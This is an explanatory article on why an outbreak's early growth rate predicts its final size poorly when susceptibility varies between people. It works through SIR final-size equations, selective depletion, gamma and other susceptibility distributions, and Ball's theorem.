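# Why early growth rates are poor predictors of final outbreak size when susceptibility varies widely

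## How is an early growth rate turned into a forecast of final size?

An outbreak of a new infectious disease usually begins with exponential growth, in which the number of new infections doubles at roughly regular intervals. Growth then slows because people who have recovered are immune, leaving fewer who can catch the infection. The outbreak eventually dies out, typically with part of the population never infected. Epidemiologists call the fraction that was infected the final size. Health authorities want to know it early because it determines how many hospital beds and vaccine doses they will need, but in the first weeks the growth rate is often the only thing anyone can measure.

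A standard calculation converts the early growth rate into the average number of people each case infects, then that number into the outbreak's final size. The mathematics goes back to a 1927 paper by W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick, which Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, call the highlight of the field. In its usual form the calculation treats everyone as equally easy to infect, but susceptibility varies, and where a few people are far more susceptible than the rest, the forecast can be much too high.

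### From growth rate to reproduction number

The early growth rate, r, is the exponential rate per day at which new infections rise while almost everyone is still uninfected. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or about 0.69/r, so an outbreak that doubles every 7 days has an r of about 0.099 per day.

Analysts estimate the growth rate, r, by fitting an exponential curve to early case counts, and the result depends on how many weeks they include. In *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, Ma (2020) simulated an outbreak among 10,000 people and fitted the curve to increasingly long periods. A short period contains few cases, so chance strongly affects the estimate. A long period includes weeks when growth has already slowed, so the estimate falls below the true initial rate. Ma knows of no reliable way to choose the length of the period.

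Getting any further than r takes a model. The simplest is the homogeneous SIR model, in which all people are identical and mix at random. At any moment a fraction s of the population is susceptible, a fraction i is infectious, and a fraction z is "removed", meaning recovered and immune, or dead. Three equations describe the flow between these groups:

ds/dt = −β s i

di/dt = β s i − γ i

dz/dt = γ i

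Here β is the number of people per day whom one infectious person would infect if everyone were susceptible. Only a fraction s of the people they meet are still susceptible, so new infections occur at the rate β s i. Infectious people recover at the rate γ, so the mean infectious period is 1/γ. The first equation subtracts new infections from the susceptible group, the second adds them to the infectious group and subtracts recoveries, and the third adds those recoveries to the recovered group.

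At the start, s is very close to 1, so the second equation reduces to di/dt = (β − γ) i, and i grows exponentially at the rate r = β − γ.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people a typical case infects at the start of an outbreak in a fully susceptible population. In the SIR model a case infects β people a day for an average of 1/γ days, so R0 = β/γ. Putting r + γ in place of β gives the conversion:

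R0 = 1 + r/γ = 1 + r × (mean infectious period)

Suppose the mean infectious period is 10 days and infections double every 7 days, which is a growth rate of about 0.099 per day. Then R0 = 1 + 0.099 × 10 = 1.99, or about 2.

The same r would have given a different R0 under a different assumption about generation intervals, the times between one person's infection and the moment that person infects someone else. In the SIR model, these intervals vary a great deal around their mean. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that the rival formulas for converting r into a reproduction number differ only in the shape they assume for the distribution of these intervals. If every interval has the same length T, then R0 = exp(rT), and no other distribution with the same mean gives a higher value. When intervals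 vary, an outbreak grows faster for a given R0 because early transmissions have time to start further chains, so a given growth rate requires a smaller R0. With a mean interval of 10 days, the example's R0 rises from 2.0 under the SIR model to 2.7 if all intervals are equal.

The range of possible reproduction numbers is narrower when generation intervals are short compared with the doubling time. For the 1918 influenza pandemic in American cities, Wallinga and Lipsitch used a growth rate of 0.20 per day and a mean generation interval of 2.85 days. The SIR formula gave a reproduction number of 1.57, the upper bound was 1.77, and the intervals observed in Japanese households gave 1.73.

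### From reproduction number to final size

As immunity builds up, each case infects fewer people. The effective reproduction number, Re, is the same average as R0 but taken at a later moment, after some people have become immune or behaviour has changed. With behaviour constant, the SIR model makes it simply R0 × s. It falls to 1 when s reaches 1/R0, and the fraction of the population infected by that moment is the herd immunity threshold:

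herd immunity threshold = 1 − 1/R0

For an R0 of 2 this is 50%.

The outbreak continues after Re reaches 1. In the example, about 15% of the population is infectious at that point. These people each infect slightly fewer than one other person on average, and the people they infect then infect others. New infections decline, but enough still occur to bring the final size well above the threshold.

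To find it, divide the first SIR equation by the third. Time and i both cancel, leaving ds/dz = −R0 s. If the outbreak began with almost everyone susceptible, the solution is s = exp(−R0 z). At the end nobody is infectious, so everyone is either removed or still susceptible. Writing Z for the final size, z equals Z, s equals 1 − Z, and therefore

Z = 1 − exp(−R0 Z)

Z appears on both sides, so people usually solve the equation by trial or by computer. With R0 = 2, substituting Z = 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 1 − exp(−1.6) = 0.798, which is close to 0.8, so the final size is about 80%.

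Diekmann and colleagues interpret the equation in terms of the probability of escaping infection. By the end of the outbreak, a fraction Z of the population has been infectious, exposing everyone to a total infection pressure of R0 × Z. The probability that one person escapes infection under this pressure is exp(−R0 Z), which must equal the fraction who escaped, 1 − Z.

The final size climbs steeply once R0 passes 1 and then levels off. An R0 of 1.1 gives a final size of 18%, 1.5 gives 58%, and 2.7 gives 91%. *Stochastic epidemic models* (Britton, 2009) also reports the 58% figure. So the choice of generation interval alone can move the forecast for a 7-day doubling time from 80% to 91%. A small error in r matters much more for a slowly growing outbreak than for a fast one.

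Epidemiologists call the infections that come after the threshold the overshoot. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* that the overshoot in the homogeneous model cannot exceed 29.8% of the population, a maximum reached at an R0 of about 2.15. The overshoot in the 7-day example is very close to that maximum.

Nguyen and colleagues also applied the model to the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, where control measures were light. An early reproduction number of 2.3 implies an overshoot (final size minus the herd immunity threshold) of 29%, and they estimated 30% from antibody surveys, corrected for fading antibodies. They take the match as a sign that a simple SIR model approximates the wave. But an R0 of 2.3 also implies a threshold of 57% and a final size of 86%, whereas they estimated 36% and 66% from the surveys. The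 matching overshoot is weak support for the model because both of these estimates are about 20 points below its predictions. Control measures, errors in the antibody correction and differences between people could each explain part of the shortfall.

### Two forecasts from the same growth rate

Some forecasters skip the SIR model and extend the fitted exponential curve. In a city of one million people with 1,000 infections so far, and a total that doubles every 7 days, this method predicts 1,024,000 infections after ten weeks, more than the city's population. The curve doesn't account for the number of people still susceptible, so its growth never slows. This does little harm over two or three weeks, but it makes a forecast for the whole outbreak meaningless.

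With the same r, the SIR model forecasts that growth will slow as more people are infected. The doubling time lengthens from 7 days to nearly 9 once 10% of the city has been infected, and to 14 days at 25%. Growth stops at 50%, and the outbreak ends at just under 800,000 infections. The model accounts for the falling number of susceptible people, so it does not assume that exponential growth continues forever. Its weakness is that it assumes the people still susceptible are as easy to infect as those already infected.

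Both forecasts hold β constant, so both will be too high if people start avoiding one another or the authorities intervene.

### How people differ

*A primer on the use of probability generating functions* (2018) lists three conditions for the final-size equation: transmission reaches people at random, the average case infects R0 others, and everyone is equally susceptible. The last condition is easy to miss because the SIR equations have no symbol for it. It is implicit in the term β s i, which depends on how many susceptible people are left, not on which people they are. The primer's conditions allow variation in how many people each case infects, but not in susceptibility.

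Susceptibility is a person's relative rate of becoming infected under a given infection pressure, scaled so that the population mean is 1. Someone with a susceptibility of 2 becomes infected at twice the average rate in the same surroundings. Susceptibility can depend on past exposure to a related germ, the strength of the immune response, and habits such as wearing a mask.

Infectivity is how many others a person tends to infect once infected. It depends on factors like how much virus the person sheds and for how long. Large differences in infectivity can produce superspreading, in which a few cases cause most of the onward infections. A person can be highly infectious without having been especially easy to infect.

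Contact activity is a person's rate of contacts, and it affects both their risk of catching an infection and how many people they can pass it to. A bartender with an ordinary immune system meets more infectious people than a night watchman does and, once infected, exposes more people.

*The interplay of network structure and correlated infectious traits in epidemic models* (Gupta and Landry, 2026) models infectivity, susceptibility and contacts separately. An infectious person infects a susceptible contact at a rate equal to β times the infectious person's infectivity times the contact's susceptibility, and a network records who meets whom. When people mix at random, R0 is proportional to the population average of the product of infectivity and susceptibility. If the two traits are unrelated, that average equals the product of their means, so R0 does not depend on how widely either trait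 varies. If they rise together, R0 is higher. Variation in contact activity also raises R0, because people with more contacts are more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it on.

In a population where people differ only in susceptibility, the early growth rate depends on the mean susceptibility and on nothing else about its distribution, but the final size depends on the whole distribution because infection tends to remove the most susceptible people first. Izyumtseva, KhudaBukhsh and colleagues (2026) derive both results in *From Individual-Based Stochastic Epidemics to Heterogeneous SIR Equations*.

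Waiting for somewhat more data does not help much. In the 7-day example, when 1% of the population has been infected, the SIR model puts the doubling time at 7.1 days instead of 7.0, a change too small to detect in real case reports. Rose, Medford and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity in susceptibility dictates the order of epidemiological models*, make the same point about models with different amounts of variation. These models all give the same R0 when fitted to the exponential phase, and their predictions diverge only after a fair share of the susceptible population has been infected. By then governments have usually made most of their early decisions.

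The difficulty is therefore that analysts measure r while almost nobody is immune, but the final size depends on how immunity accumulates and in whom. Lunelli and Pugliese, in *Final attack ratio in SIR epidemic models for multigroup populations*, looked for a usable link between r and final size in simulated populations of 100 groups of 1,000 people, with within-group transmission rates that varied from group to group. They estimated r from the simulated case counts, much as an analyst would in a real outbreak. Outbreaks that grew faster tended to end larger, but at any given growth rate, the final size tended to be smaller where the groups differed more. Lunelli and Pugliese found no general rule for converting the growth rate into a final size.

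## Why does an outbreak slow down when its most susceptible people are infected first?

Suppose the city of one million people, with an R0 of 2, contains two groups. One person in ten has a susceptibility of 8, and everyone else has 0.222, which keeps the mean at 1. People mix at random, and all cases are equally infectious.

At the start, each case infects two people on average. The highly susceptible group makes up only 10% of the city but accounts for 80% of its total susceptibility (0.1 × 8 = 0.8). So, on average, 1.6 of the two new cases are in that group and 0.4 are among the other 900,000 people. Early growth depends mostly on these 100,000 highly susceptible people, and it slows as they become immune. If all of them were immune, each case would infect at most 0.4 others on average, too few to keep the outbreak going.

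Infection removes the most susceptible people early, which lowers the mean susceptibility of those who remain. Epidemiologists call this selective depletion. Growth in the two-group city slows both because fewer people are left to infect and because those people are harder to infect, while in the homogeneous SIR model it slows only for the first reason. Re falls to 1 in the two-group city when 8.6% of the population has caught the infection, and the outbreak ends at about 15%. In the homogeneous model, with the same R0 and the same early growth, the figures are 50% and 80%.

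### The chance of escaping infection

We can calculate the final size from each person's chance of escaping infection. When a fraction i of the city is infectious, a person with a susceptibility of 1 becomes infected at the rate βi per day, and a person with a susceptibility of x at the rate xβi. The cumulative infection pressure, A, is βi added up over time since the outbreak began. McKeigue (2022), in *A tutorial in the mathematical theory of models for an epidemic*, describes A as the expected number of infectious contacts for a person whose susceptibility is 1.

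Now split A into many small steps, each of size a. In one step, a person with susceptibility x has a chance of about xa of becoming infected, and so a chance of 1 − xa of escaping. There are A/a steps, and the person has to escape in every one of them, which has probability (1 − xa)^(A/a). As the steps get smaller, this approaches

probability of escape = exp(−xA)

When A reaches 0.3, a person with a susceptibility of 1 has a 74% chance of still being uninfected. The chance is 9% at a susceptibility of 8 and 94% at 0.222.

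The uninfected fraction of the whole population, s, is the average of these escape probabilities over everyone in the original population:

s = average of exp(−xA)

Mathematicians call this average, taken as a function of A, the Laplace transform of the initial susceptibility distribution, and Klemm and Ravera (2022), in *On SIR-type epidemiological models and population heterogeneity effects*, describe the susceptible population in exactly these terms. For the two-group city it is

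s = 0.1 exp(−8A) + 0.9 exp(−0.222A)

The term with the 8 counts the uninfected members of the highly susceptible group and shrinks quickly as the pressure builds up, while the other term hardly changes. A population with more groups has more terms, and for a continuous distribution the sum becomes an integral. Different susceptibility distributions always have different Laplace transforms, so the averaging loses no information about the distribution.

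One step remains. All cases are equally infectious, so the total pressure by the end of the outbreak is R0 × Z, just as in the homogeneous model. Therefore

1 − Z = average of exp(−x R0 Z)

If everyone has a susceptibility of 1, this reduces to the homogeneous final-size equation. For the two-group city, Z = 0.148 gives A = 0.296. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 0.094 + 0.9 × 0.936 = 0.852, which equals 1 − Z, so the final size is about 15%. The probability of escaping infection is 0.094 in the highly susceptible group and 0.936 for everyone else, so the outbreak infects 91% of the first group and 6% of the second, or roughly 91,000 and 57,000 people.

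Novozhilov (2008) derived this final-size equation for an arbitrary initial distribution in *On the spread of epidemics in a closed heterogeneous population*. A later review, *Epidemiological models with parametric heterogeneity* (Novozhilov, 2012), adds that the equation does not require a particular distribution of infectious periods. For a given R0, the timing of transmission affects how long the outbreak lasts but not its final size.

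### Why early growth shows none of this

People with susceptibility x become infected at the rate xβi, and a fraction exp(−xA) of them is still uninfected. Adding up over everyone gives

new infections per day = β i × average of x exp(−xA)

The rate of new infections can be written as β m s i, where m is the mean susceptibility of the people still uninfected. The only difference from the SIR model is the factor m.

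At the start nobody has been removed, so A is 0, s is 1 and m is simply the population mean, which is also 1. New infections then occur at the rate βi, exactly as in the SIR model, so r is still β − γ and R0 is still β/γ. The variance of susceptibility appears nowhere in either. Novozhilov concluded that the homogeneous model is good enough for deciding whether an infection can invade a population at all. It stops being good enough once m starts to fall, because the effective reproduction number is now

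Re = R0 × m × s

and the homogeneous model leaves out m.

### How fast the mean susceptibility falls

New cases are, on average, more susceptible than the people who remain uninfected. Rose and colleagues calculate that the average new case is twice as susceptible as the average uninfected person when susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, in which many people have low susceptibility and progressively fewer have high susceptibility. The more widely people differ, the bigger this gap becomes and the faster the average susceptibility of the uninfected falls.

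There is an exact rule for the speed. The mean susceptibility of the uninfected is

m = (average of x exp(−xA)) / (average of exp(−xA))

Differentiate this with respect to A. The top of the fraction changes at the rate −(average of x² exp(−xA)), and the bottom at the rate −(average of x exp(−xA)). The quotient rule then gives m² minus the mean of x² among the uninfected, which is the variance of their susceptibility with a minus sign in front:

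dm/dA = −V

For each unit of infection pressure, the mean susceptibility of uninfected people, m, falls at a rate equal to the current variance in their susceptibility, V. Izyumtseva and colleagues call this the selection identity. If everyone is equally susceptible, V is zero and m does not change.

In the two-group city, V starts at 5.4. When 1% of the population has been infected, A is also about 0.01, so m has fallen by about 5%, while the number of uninfected people has fallen by only 1%. Together these declines lower Re by about 6%, compared with 1% in the homogeneous model. In *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks*, Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2024) express the same result as a multiplier, with Re falling 1 + V times as fast as the uninfected fraction early in an outbreak.

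The variance V falls from 5.4 to about 0.7 by the end of the outbreak, when the highly susceptible make up only about 1% of the people still uninfected and m has fallen to 0.31. Selective depletion is fastest at the beginning and slows as it reduces the differences in susceptibility that cause it.

Vaccinating people at random leaves m at 1, because it takes people from both groups in proportion to their size. With an R0 of 2, a fully protective vaccine therefore has to reach half the population to bring Re down to 1, however much people differ in susceptibility. In the two-group city, infection brings Re down to 1 after reaching 8.6% of the population. Bootsma and colleagues therefore call an unchecked outbreak a far more efficient way to immunise a population with large differences in susceptibility. It is more efficient per person immunised, but all of those people have to be infected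 first. Bootsma and colleagues also point out that reaching the threshold by vaccination avoids the overshoot, because there is no reservoir of infectious people.

### A falling risk in people who do not change

In the two-group city, each person's susceptibility stays fixed at 8 or 0.222, but the average among the uninfected drops by more than two-thirds because the most susceptible people tend to be infected first.

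The same effect occurs in survival statistics, where frailty means an unobserved, lasting difference between individuals in their risk of an event such as death. For example, if half of 1,000 patients have a constant 20% risk of dying each year and the other half have a constant 2% risk, 11% of the patients die in the first year. The high-risk patients tend to die sooner, so the survivors are increasingly low-risk, and the death rate drops to 6.8% in the sixth year and 4.1% in the eleventh. A doctor who saw only the overall rate could mistakenly conclude that the patients were getting better.

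Transmission seems to weaken during an outbreak, although no one's susceptibility has changed. Izyumtseva and colleagues compare this to the illusions that James Vaupel and Anatoli Yashin described in "Heterogeneity's ruses" in 1985. An analyst who fits a homogeneous model to the slowdown has to explain it some other way, perhaps by a change in behaviour that never happened.

The standard frailty model, as Novozhilov sets it out, uses the same mathematics. A person's risk at any time is a common risk multiplied by that person's frailty. The fraction who survive is then the average of exp(−frailty × accumulated common risk), which is the formula for s with the variables renamed.

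Unlike the patients in the hospital example, whose risks did not depend on how many others had died, people in an outbreak face infection pressure created by those who are infectious. Removing the highly susceptible early therefore protects the rest. In the homogeneous outbreak, the total pressure is about 1.6, which would give a person with a susceptibility of 0.222 a 30% chance of infection. In the two-group city, the total is only 0.3, and the same person's chance is 6%.

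An outbreak slows in this way only if differences in susceptibility last. Suppose each person's susceptibility were redrawn every morning from the same distribution. People infected on Monday would tend to be those who were more susceptible that day, but those who escaped would be no more resistant than average on Tuesday. Over weeks, everyone would face about the same total risk, and the outbreak would follow the homogeneous model. A survey that measured susceptibility on a single day could not distinguish this population from one with lasting differences.

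### Gamma-distributed susceptibility

Real populations are unlikely to fall into two groups. Modellers usually assume that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. With the mean set to 1, the shape parameter k alone determines the curve. The variance is 1/k, and the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 1/√k. When k is large, nearly everyone's susceptibility is close to 1. When k = 1, the distribution is exponential. When k is below 1, most people have very low susceptibility and a few have very high susceptibility. Rose and colleagues call k = 0.25 an "80:20" distribution, because the most susceptible 20% of people account for about 80% of total susceptibility.

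The gamma distribution has a property that makes the calculation easy. Its density at susceptibility x is proportional to

x^(k−1) exp(−kx)

After a cumulative pressure A, a fraction exp(−xA) of the people at each x is still uninfected. Multiplying the two gives a density among the uninfected proportional to

x^(k−1) exp(−(k + A)x)

This is another gamma distribution with the same k. The pressure has changed only the number in the exponential, which sets the scale. People with high susceptibility have gone, but the remaining distribution is a shrunken copy of the original, with the same CV and a mean of

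m = k/(k + A) = 1/(1 + A/k)

For each unit of pressure, uninfected people become infected at the rate m, so ds/dA = −m s. The solution that starts at s = 1 is

s = (1 + A/k)^(−k)

Comparing the last two formulas shows that m = s^(1/k). The unobservable mean susceptibility can therefore be replaced by a power of the uninfected fraction, and new infections occur at the rate

β i s^(1 + 1/k)

Under the power-law incidence result, new infections are proportional to a power of s, the uninfected fraction. That power is 1 in the SIR model, 2 at k = 1 and 5 at k = 0.25. At k = 0.25, a 10% drop in s therefore cuts the infections caused by each case by 41%. McKeigue points out that a modeller who makes new infections proportional to s has assumed that people do not differ in susceptibility, except between any groups the model lists explicitly.

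The threshold and the final size follow directly. Re is R0 s^(1 + 1/k), and setting it to 1 gives

herd immunity threshold = 1 − R0^(−1/(1 + 1/k))

Putting A = R0 Z into the formula for s gives

1 − Z = (1 + R0 Z/k)^(−k)

As k grows, both formulas approach the homogeneous ones. Solving the equation for Z usually takes a computer, but at k = 1, where susceptibility is exponentially distributed, it can be solved by hand to give Z = 1 − 1/R0. This is the homogeneous herd immunity threshold, so the outbreak ends at the size where it would only start to decline in the homogeneous model.

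With an R0 of 2, the results are as follows.

| Shape parameter k | CV | Share of total susceptibility among the most susceptible 20% | Herd immunity threshold | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No variation | 0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 52% | 29% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 80% | 13% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 95% | 6% | 11% |

All four outbreaks begin with the same growth rate. In the city of a million, the forecast from that one growth rate ranges from almost 800,000 infections to about 110,000. (The comparison keeps R0 and the mean susceptibility fixed, and other ways of matching populations can give different results.)

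In the row for k = 0.25, only 13% of people have been infected when Re reaches 1, so s is still 0.87. That alone would lower Re from 2 to 1.74. The rest of the decline comes from the drop in the mean susceptibility of the uninfected to 0.57. The overshoot is also smaller, at 10% of the population instead of 30%.

Variation in susceptibility still lowers the herd immunity threshold when R0 is higher. For R0 between 2.5 and 4, Klemm and Ravera give thresholds of 60% to 75% if everyone is equally susceptible, and 26% to 50% if susceptibility varies with k between 0.5 and 1.

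The value of k depends on the disease and the population. Rose and colleagues report that published estimates are typically below 1, but the work they cite includes studies of an insect virus and malaria, and a k measured for malaria is a poor guide to its value for a new respiratory virus. The formulas also assume that highly susceptible people are no more infectious than others once infected. This assumption is reasonable when susceptibility varies because of past immunity, but much less so when it varies because some people meet more people than others do.

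### Other distributions

Two reasons are given for assuming that susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, but neither is evidence about how people actually differ. McKeigue gives a statistical reason, that the gamma and the log-normal (a similar curve with a heavier tail) require the fewest additional assumptions given certain limited information. The tutorial adds that the gamma is more convenient mathematically.

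Rose and colleagues give a better argument, that infection itself pushes many other distributions towards the gamma. An infection pressure A multiplies any starting curve by exp(−xA), where x is susceptibility. This removes the most susceptible people fastest, so as A grows, more of what remains comes from the part of the curve near zero. If the starting curve behaves like x^(k−1) near zero, the remainder increasingly resembles a gamma distribution with shape parameter k. For example, a curve that falls in a straight line from its highest point at zero approaches an exponential, which is a gamma with k = 1. Rose and colleagues showed this in simulations and proved it for continuous distributions that can be written as a power series.

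They then simulated outbreaks with several starting distributions of susceptibility. One that was close to a gamma distribution with k = 0.25 produced almost the same outbreak as the gamma. A flat distribution and one with two peaks were still some way from a gamma when their outbreaks ended, because an outbreak generates only limited infection pressure. With an R0 of 2 and k = 0.25, the cumulative pressure, A, never gets above about 0.46, which is too little to change the lower part of the distribution much.

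Some distributions never become gamma. In the two-group city, more infection pressure would leave a population in which nearly everyone has a susceptibility of 0.222. If some people are completely immune from the start, they make up a growing share of those who remain uninfected. Novozhilov shows that the inverse Gaussian, which statisticians also use to model frailty, keeps its form under selection. Its CV falls as the outbreak goes on, so selective depletion weakens faster than with a gamma.

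The mean and variance of susceptibility are enough to predict how quickly growth first slows, but they don't determine the outbreak's final size. In three populations with an R0 of 2, a mean susceptibility of 1 and a variance of 5.4, the final size is 15% if the population consists of the two groups, 18% if susceptibility follows a gamma distribution and 24% if it follows an inverse Gaussian. Novozhilov makes this point to warn against approximations that track only the mean and variance.

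It is easy to assume a gamma distribution without realizing it. The ecologist Greg Dwyer and colleagues derived the final-size equation twice, once by assuming a gamma distribution and once by assuming only that the CV stays constant during the outbreak. Both derivations gave the same equation, so the researchers inferred that the gamma assumption was not strictly necessary. Novozhilov later showed that the gamma is the only continuous distribution whose CV stays constant, which means the second derivation had implicitly assumed it too.

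The power law can still be a useful approximation. McKeigue notes that it comes close to the curves that other families of distributions produce, since all of them must fall smoothly from R0 to zero as people become infected. But the k that fits best need not match the true variance. To reproduce the final outbreak size of 24% in the inverse Gaussian population, a gamma model needs a variance of about 3.7, although the true variance is 5.4. A modeller who put the correctly measured variance into the gamma formula would forecast too small an outbreak.

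### From two kinds of people to any distribution

The idea is much older than its use in forecasting. J. J. Gart analysed an epidemic with two kinds of susceptible people in 1968, and Frank Ball extended the analysis to several kinds in 1985. Novozhilov credits Ball with the first final-size equation for a population whose groups differ in susceptibility.

E. B. Wilson and J. Worcester were already using powers of the number of susceptible people in 1945, and later modellers found that such formulas improved the fit of simple models, but nobody had a mechanism for them. In 1997, while studying a virus of gypsy moths, Dwyer, Joseph Elkinton and John Buonaccorsi showed that a gamma distribution of susceptibility produces the power law exactly. Novozhilov then showed that a model with any fixed distribution of susceptibility can be replaced by a homogeneous one in which new infections depend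 on s through some curve, and gave the formula for the curve. *A systematic procedure for incorporating separable static heterogeneity into compartmental epidemic models* (Diekmann and Inaba, 2022) gives a general method for adding fixed differences between people to models with more stages of infection, without adding equations.

These derivations describe the population as a smooth quantity that flows from one group to another. A real outbreak is a series of chance events, and Izyumtseva and colleagues modeled it that way. Each person in their model has a fixed susceptibility x and a threshold, the amount of cumulative pressure they can withstand before becoming infected. The threshold is random, with an average of 1/x, so highly susceptible people tend to have low thresholds, but a few have high ones. As cases accumulate, the pressure rises for everyone, and each person becomes infected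 when it passes their threshold. Thomas Sellke introduced such thresholds in 1983 for a population with uniform susceptibility.

In a small population, chance makes each run of this model different. Izyumtseva and colleagues proved that these differences vanish as the population grows, and that the uninfected fraction approaches the average of exp(−xA). The proof holds for any susceptibility distribution with a finite mean, so the smooth equations do not require a gamma distribution or any other particular form. The proof also assumes lasting immunity. If people can be reinfected, the cumulative pressure no longer determines who is still susceptible, and the exp(−xA) formula cannot be applied directly.

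## Does variation in susceptibility always make an outbreak smaller?

In every example so far, the population with varied susceptibility had a smaller outbreak than a uniform population with the same R0. This is true of any distribution of susceptibility, as long as people differ in nothing else and mix at random. But the varied population can have the larger outbreak if the two populations don't have the same mean susceptibility.

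### Populations with the same early growth

Suppose everyone in one population has a susceptibility of 1, while susceptibility in another varies around a mean of 1. If all cases are equally infectious, each person's susceptibility stays fixed, and recovery brings lasting immunity, the two outbreaks have the same R0 and the same early growth rate.

The proof that the uniform population has the larger outbreak uses Jensen's inequality. For a curve that bends upwards, the average of the curve's values is at least as high as its value at the average. The chance of escaping infection, exp(−xA), is such a curve in x. For example, suppose half the people have a susceptibility of 0 and half have 2. When the cumulative pressure A reaches 1, everyone in the first half and 14% of the second half are still uninfected, which is 57% of the population. In the uniform population the figure is 37%. In general,

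average of exp(−xA) ≥ exp(−A)

and the two sides are equal only if everyone is equally susceptible or A is 0.

Now let Z be the final size in the varied population. The total pressure is R0 × Z, so

Z = 1 − average of exp(−x R0 Z) < 1 − exp(−R0 Z)

1 − exp(−R0 Z) is greater than Z only when Z is below the uniform population's final size, so the varied population's outbreak must be smaller.

Frank Ball proved this in 1985. *Heterogeneity in Epidemic Models and Its Effect on the Spread of Infection* (Andersson and Britton, 1998) explains that Ball's theorem is stronger than the version above. It covers populations of any size and infections up to any date, so the uniform population is always at least as likely as the varied one to have passed a given number of infections.

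### Populations with the same average resistance

Andersson and Britton warned against the common view that variation in susceptibility always makes an outbreak smaller. They measured resistance by people's infection thresholds, which average 1/x among people with susceptibility x.

Two populations with the same mean susceptibility usually differ in average resistance. In the two-group city, average resistance is 0.1/8 + 0.9/0.222, or about 4.1, while in a uniform city with a susceptibility of 1 it is 1. A uniform city with an average resistance of 4.1 would have a susceptibility of 0.246. Its R0 would be 0.49 instead of 2, so it would have no large outbreak, while the outbreak in the two-group city infects 15% of the population.

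Andersson and Britton kept average resistance the same and found that a uniform population has the largest outbreak if its R0 is at least 2.31. Below that value, some population with varied resistance has a larger one. For example, when R0 is 1.5 in the uniform population, the outbreak infects 58% of people. If half the people are instead 4.3 times as susceptible and the other half 0.57 times as susceptible, average resistance is unchanged, but the outbreak infects 73%.

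The varied population in this example has an R0 of 3.6. With a mean infectious period of 10 days, its infections would at first double every 2.6 days, compared with every 14 days in the uniform population, so a forecaster could easily tell the two apart. But a forecaster who applied the homogeneous model to the faster growth would predict a final size of 97%, which would still be much too high.

A varied population always has a higher R0 than a uniform one with the same average resistance. This is the wrong comparison for a forecaster, who has measured r and wants to know how outbreaks that grow at that rate can end. Populations with the same r and the same generation intervals have the same R0, whatever their average resistance. Nobody can observe the thresholds, and Andersson and Britton themselves call them "a purely mathematical construction". Izyumtseva and colleagues add that average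 resistance is infinite when susceptibility follows a gamma distribution with k of 1 or less. A uniform population with infinite average resistance could not have an outbreak.

The result shows that variation doesn't by itself make an outbreak smaller. If a tenth of a uniform population became more susceptible and nobody else changed, R0 would rise and the outbreak would be larger.

Variation in susceptibility also doesn't make an outbreak less likely to start. A single imported case may infect nobody or start a chain that soon dies out. In Andersson and Britton's model, the chance of a large outbreak depends on the mean susceptibility, not the variation around it. With an R0 of 2 and the infectious periods of the SIR model, that chance is 50% in both the two-group city and the uniform one.

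### Populations with the same mean and variance

Ball's theorem doesn't give the size of the reduction, and even knowing the mean and variance of susceptibility isn't enough to determine it. The varied populations in this table all have a mean susceptibility of 1 and a variance of 4 (a CV of 2), and every outbreak starts with a reproduction number of 2.

| Distribution of susceptibility | Final size |
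|---|---|
| No variation | 80% |
| Four-fifths fully immune, the rest equally susceptible | 16% |
| Beta, with values between 0 and 10 | 19% |
| Gamma (k = 0.25) | 23% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 29% |
| Lognormal | 35% |

In the population with an immune group, the outbreak is an ordinary homogeneous one among the fifth of people who can catch the infection, and it reaches 80% of them, or 16% of everyone. The reproduction number of 2 is strictly an effective reproduction number in this case, because most people are immune from the start. Tekeli, Pugliese and Soresina (2025), in *SEIR models with host heterogeneity*, proved that such a population always has a smaller outbreak than one with gamma-distributed susceptibility, the same variance and the same early reproduction number. In their calculations, beta distributions, which have an upper limit on susceptibility, gave outbreak sizes between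 the two.

Outbreaks are larger when susceptibility follows a lognormal distribution than when it follows a gamma with the same CV. *On the Simultaneous Inference of Susceptibility Distributions and Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions* (Mohammed, 2026) compared the two in simulated outbreaks with an R0 of 3, dividing the population into 100 groups by susceptibility. At a CV of 0.5, the lognormal outbreak was only about 1% larger. At a CV of 2, it was 49% larger, and daily infections peaked 31% higher. With 10 groups, the difference in final size at a CV of 2 was only 13%, because so few groups compress the lognormal's long tail. Even 100 groups understate the difference. Solving the final-size equation for the continuous distributions at a CV of 2 gives 33% of the population infected for the gamma and 53% for the lognormal, which makes the lognormal outbreak about 60% larger.

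All the varied outbreaks in the table begin to slow in the same way, because their variances are equal. They diverge as the mean susceptibility of the uninfected, m, falls at different speeds. For the gamma, m is s⁴ here, where s is the uninfected fraction. For the inverse Gaussian, a formula that Izyumtseva and colleagues derive gives

m = 1/(1 − 4 ln s)

When 10% of the population has been infected, m is 0.66 for the gamma distribution and 0.70 for the inverse Gaussian. At 20%, it is 0.41 and 0.53. In the population with an immune group, m is 0.56 at 10% and would be 0 at 20%, because no susceptible people would be left.

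Mohammed attributes the larger lognormal outbreak to the distribution's heavy tail, in which extremely susceptible people keep transmission going for longer. The middle of the distribution probably matters more. People in the tail account for much of the variance, but they catch the infection almost at once and are too few to add much to the total number of infections. Once they are gone, the remaining population is less varied, and its typical members are easier to infect than those in the gamma population. The median susceptibility is 0.45 in the lognormal population and 0.17 in the gamma.

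Tekeli and colleagues proved that greater variance in susceptibility makes an outbreak smaller within the gamma family of distributions, but this does not always hold across different families. With an R0 of 2, the final size is 23% in a gamma population with a variance of 4 and 24% in an inverse Gaussian population with a variance of 5.4. The lognormal population in the table has about the same final size as a gamma population with half its variance.

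The shape of the susceptibility distribution matters much less when people differ only a little. Tekeli and colleagues simulated outbreaks with an R0 of 2 and a variance in susceptibility of one-third, using a gamma distribution and three beta distributions, one of them flat and another with two peaks. The final sizes were nearly the same.

### Vaccination at random

Random vaccination, unlike infection, does not remove the most susceptible people first, so a herd immunity threshold reached through infection does not show how many people to vaccinate.

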